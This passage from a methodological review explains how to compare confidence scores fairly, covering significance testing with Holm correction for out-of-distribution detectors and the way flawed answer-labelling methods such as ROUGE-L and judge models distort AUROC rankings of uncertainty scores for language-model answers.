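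They then tested every pair of scores for a significant difference. Thirteen scores make 78 pairs, so at the 5% level about four pairs would look different by chance even if all the scores were equally good. To account for this, they used the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/78, or 0.00064, the next below 0.05/77, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that pair and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

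Traub and colleagues weakened their tests by treating the 500 resamples as 500 separate observations. If score A beats score B in 55% of resamples, a very small lead, a simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.01 with 500 resamples and practically zero with 5,000, although nobody has collected any new data. It is safer to report the share of resamples that A wins and an interval for the difference. Traub and colleagues also found a few pairs in which the score with the worse average rank was significantly better according to the test, and they advise against choosing a score by rank alone.

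Averaging over the networks before ranking also leaves out the variation between seeds. A procedure that covers both sources of error is:

1. Fix the network code, training recipe, stopping rule and list of seeds before looking at any OOD results.
2. Train the networks and save their logits in at least 32 bits, converting them to 64 bits before any softmax.
3. Compute every score on every network, and take the differences between scores network by network.
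4. Resample the networks and the test images together, using the same draws for every score, and recompute the average differences and ranks each time.
5. Report the result for each network, the average difference with its interval, and how often each score took each rank.
6. If the paper claims significance, test the differences between networks and apply the Holm correction.

The last step limits how many claims a small experiment can support. If A beats B on all five networks, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06, which isn't significant even without a correction. With the correction, comparing all 78 pairs of 13 scores would take at least 12 networks. Three planned comparisons, such as a new score against three baselines, would take at least seven. Tests that assume normally distributed differences can reach significance with fewer networks, but five are too few to check that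 assumption.

A method that changes training can't share its networks with the baselines, so it loses most of the benefit of pairing and needs more runs. Training many large networks may also take too much compute, as Szyc and colleagues acknowledge. For post-hoc scores, an option that needs less compute is to test on public networks trained with different recipes, as *One Model, Many Behaviors* did.

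## Comparing scores on language-model answers

An image classifier's prediction is labelled a failure if the predicted class differs from the true one. But a language model can word a correct answer in different ways. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was published, it may reply "1813" or give a whole sentence that contains the date. The evaluator therefore needs a method for comparing each answer with the dataset's reference answer, and that method can make mistakes.

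### Three ways to label an answer

**String overlap** counts shared words. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If its length is $\ell$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\ell}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

An answer counts as correct if its $F_1$ reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples of answers that this rule mislabels. The correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has an $F_1$ of only 2/13, or 0.15, against the reference "1813". With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer longer than five words is labelled wrong. The wrong answer "23 episodes" has an $F_1$ of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it is labelled correct.

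**A similarity model** turns both texts into vectors and measures how close they are. It needs a threshold too.

**A judging model** is a second language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the generated answer as input, and outputs whether the two answers match. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses its judge only for this comparison, not to assess the generated answer independently.

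*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. The most common labelling method was a judging model (26 papers), followed by string overlap (19). Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic labels checked them against human judgement.

Language-model answers also call for different confidence scores. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the words, or word pieces, in the answer, so it tends to fall as answers get longer. Perplexity instead uses the average log-probability per word or word piece. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups. Other scores come from asking the model to state its confidence, or from the probability it gives to its answer being true, called P(True).

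### Random and length-dependent label errors

Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and 25 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones are long. A content score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 80% of the time and does not depend on length. A length score ranks every short answer above every long one and does not otherwise distinguish between answers. The table gives the AUROC_f of both scores under three sets of labels.

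| Labels | Content score | Length score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 80% | 55% |
| 25 labels flipped at random (expected value) | 65% | 53% |
| The 25 long correct answers labelled wrong | 70% | 87% |

Each faulty set of labels is right for 75 of the 100 answers. Random errors pull both scores towards 50% but keep their order. The length-dependent errors reverse that order, because all 25 answers now labelled correct are short and 55 of the 75 labelled wrong are long.

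Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive both effects. If label errors are unrelated to the score once we know whether an answer is really correct, their result simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}_f - \tfrac12 = (a+b-1)\,\big(\text{true AUROC}_f - \tfrac12\big)$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. In the random case above, both are 75%, which halves every score's distance from 50% and the gap between any two scores. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly four times as many answers.

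*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels flipped with probability $p$, in which the factor is $1-2p$. It is exact only when half the answers are correct. For an accurate model, the measured AUROC_f can fall much further than this formula implies. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are correct and the judge wrongly rejects 29 of them. Its labels are 97% accurate, but 29 of the 79 answers labelled wrong are actually correct. A score with a true AUROC_f of 90% would then have a measured AUROC_f of about 75%, even if the judge's errors were unrelated to the score.

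### What happened when researchers changed the labels

Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores on four question-answering datasets with four models of about 7 billion parameters. Changing only the labelling method changed the ranking of the scores. Answer length, used as a score, was competitive under string-overlap and similarity labels but came last under labels from the two judging models.

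Each of 450 answers received four human judgements, to find out which labels to trust. The judging models agreed best with people. ROUGE-L and one of the similarity models were very sensitive to the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets. A version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer does not penalize long answers, but a model could raise its score by listing several candidate answers.

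Janiak and colleagues ran a similar test on three datasets of about 3,600 to 4,200 questions each. They compared ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows average AUROC_f for Mistral 7B, with no example answers in the prompt. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across sampled answers.

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
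| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | 90.8% | 64.4% |
| EigenScore | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 78.2% | 71.2% |
| Perplexity | 73.7% | 57.0% |

Length ranks first when ROUGE-L is used to grade the answers and third when the judge is used. The model's measured accuracy also depends on the grading method. On one dataset, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the judge, so ROUGE-L marked as wrong at least four fifths of the answers that the judge marked as correct.

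The paper's best-known figure, a performance drop of 45.9%, refers to the performance of perplexity on that dataset, which fell from 85.2% to 58.4%. That is a drop of 27 points, or 31% of the original value. The 45.9% comes from dividing the drop by the lower value.

In the table of results without example answers, a dozen single-dataset AUROCs lie between 50% and 52%, and none lies below 50%. The AUROCs of useless scores should fall on both sides of 50%, so the code may have set each score's direction after seeing the labels. That would inflate the AUROCs of any score that rises with correctness on some datasets and falls with it on others.

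Three people also labeled 200 answers, and the judge matched their labels far better than ROUGE-L did. But these answers were chosen because the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed on them, so the agreement rates don't apply to ordinary answers.

### Length is sometimes a real signal

Answers that the judge labelled wrong also tended to be longer. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC_f of 71.3%, compared with 73.2% for semantic entropy and 69.4% for EigenScore. So a length baseline is worth including even when the labels are good.

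This seems to conflict with the study by Santilli and colleagues, where length ranked last, but the prompts differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for a brief but complete sentence, while Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer. A long reply to the second prompt may be a sign that the model is hedging or elaborating on something it lacks information about.

Giving the model example answers also brought results under the two labelling methods closer together, probably because the model then wrote in the style of the references. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the length score's results with ROUGE-L labels and with judge labels shrank from 15 points to 2.

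Comparing only answers of similar length can show whether a score is useful beyond length. In the example with 100 answers, the content score gets 80% and the length score 50% on the short answers alone, even with the length-dependent label errors. But this comparison also removes any real information that length carries.

### Judging models still need checking

A judge's verdict can change with the model, the prompt or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that AUROC_f had a standard deviation of up to 4 points when they relied on a single judge. They recommend computing AUROC_f separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little. Averaging can't remove a bias that the judges share or undo the pull of AUROC_f towards 50%.

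They also tested how much a researcher could gain by picking a convenient labelling method. For each of 14 scores, they counted how often it ranked in the top three, first with an average over judges and then with the labels that suited it best. Answer length ranked in the top three 31% of the time with the average and 56% with its best labels. For the probability of the least likely word, the share rose from 13% to 50%.

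Ilia and Aziz compared automatic labels with human ones for seven scores, four models and three sets of 100 questions. They grouped the labelling methods by their $F_1$ against the human labels into good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) and bad (below 0.3). The table shows results for the score that was best under human labels in four of the twelve settings.

| Model and questions | Best score | AUROC_f, human labels | Change, good | Change, medium | Change, bad |
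| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, trivia | stated confidence | 92% | −11 points | −22 points | −19 points |
| Qwen 7B, trivia | agreement with sampled answers | 82% | −8 points | −18 points | −11 points |
| Llama 8B, ambiguous questions | P(True) | 79% | −6 points | −17 points | −37 points |
| Llama 3B, unambiguous questions | length-normalised probability | 79% | −2 points | +2 points | +11 points |

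The best score's average rank stayed between 1.0 and 2.3 in all twelve settings when the labelling methods were good, but was 4.4 or worse in nine of the twelve when they were bad.

Ilia and Aziz conclude that label errors hurt informative scores most. The formula for random errors predicts part of this, since a score at 92% has further to fall towards 50% than one at 69%. The top-ranked score also can't move up in the ranking, and with only 100 answers, some of its lead may be due to luck. But random errors can't explain a fall of 37 points from 79%, because it takes the AUROC_f well below 50%. Such a fall can happen if the errors depend on something that also affects the score.

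They also found that labelling methods with nearly the same $F_1$, even around 0.8 to 0.9, could produce quite different rankings of the scores. The evaluator should therefore check both how often a judge agrees with people and whether its labels rank the scores as people's labels do.

### Answers hidden in the prompt

Some benchmarks for detecting false answers, often called hallucinations, supply the answers instead of having the model write them. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, comparing the words in the two answers gave an AUROC_f of 98% without using the model. This baseline reads the reference answer, so it shows that a shortcut exists but doesn't show that every detector used it.

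The detectors did much worse when the model wrote freely. On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached about 91%, while methods trained without labels were near chance. On RAGTruth, which has expert labels, all 22 detectors scored between 43% and 57%.

### What a few hundred questions can resolve

In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) tested scores on a system that retrieves documents or facts before answering, with 100 to 250 questions per dataset. Julka doesn't treat AUROC_f gaps near 5 points as significant at this sample size. But when the system lost its fallback ways of finding evidence, the AUROC_f of a score based on disagreement between sampled answers fell by 52 points on 196 medical questions, with a 95% interval from 28 to 73. The interval is wide because errors were rare; the normal system got only 12 of 223 medical questions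 wrong.

GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the answers in this study. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model for the score and the labels can inflate the score's results, because the two may share mistakes. Julka therefore had Llama 3.3 70B judge the answers again. It agreed with GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 92% to 99% of the answers, and the main contrasts held.

Sampling settings also matter. With five samples per question, all five agreed in 42% of the system's wrong answers, so a score based on disagreement could not rank those errors. With plain document retrieval, the share was 59%. Taking more samples helped only a little. On one dataset, going from five samples to 20 reduced the share of errors with no disagreement from 79% to 68%.

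### A procedure for generated answers

1. **Choose the settings on separate questions.** These include the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples, the judge's instructions and any label threshold. Fix each score's direction here as well. Julka set the parameters of a score for support in a knowledge graph on the medical questions, where its AUROC_f was 76%, then kept them fixed on four other datasets, where it ranged from 38% to 68%.
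2. **Decide how to label refusals.** Janiak and colleagues count "I don't have enough information" as a wrong answer. A score that mainly detects refusals would do well under that rule, so results without refusals are worth reporting too.
3. **Label every answer with two methods.** Two judges from different model families are a good choice, ideally neither of them the model that wrote the answers. If a score needs training labels, a third model should supply them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses different judges for its training and test labels for this reason. Where possible, add a task with exact checking, such as code with unit tests.
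4. **Check a random sample by hand, without seeing the scores.** *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) checked 50 answers per model and question type and found 98% to 100% agreement with its judge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) inspected 100 outputs and found one mismatch, on a longer paraphrased answer. Finding no errors in 50 answers still leaves room for a true error rate of about 6%, which can matter a lot if the model is usually right. Look separately at long and short answers.
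5. **Compute AUROC_f for every score on the hand-checked answers, with human labels and with the judge's.** *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains why both sets of labels are useful: a small human-labelled set gives noisy estimates, and a large judge-labelled set gives biased ones. A simple correction adds the human-minus-judge difference on the checked sample to the judge's result on all answers. If the judge gives 74% on 2,000 answers, and the 200 checked ones give 80% with human labels and 75% with the judge's, the corrected estimate is 79%. Its error comes mostly from the 200.
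6. **Report answer length as a baseline under both labelling methods.** If length does much better under one of them, check that method's labels on long answers before trusting its ranking.
7. **Give the number of wrong answers and an interval for each difference between scores.** Resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to a question together.
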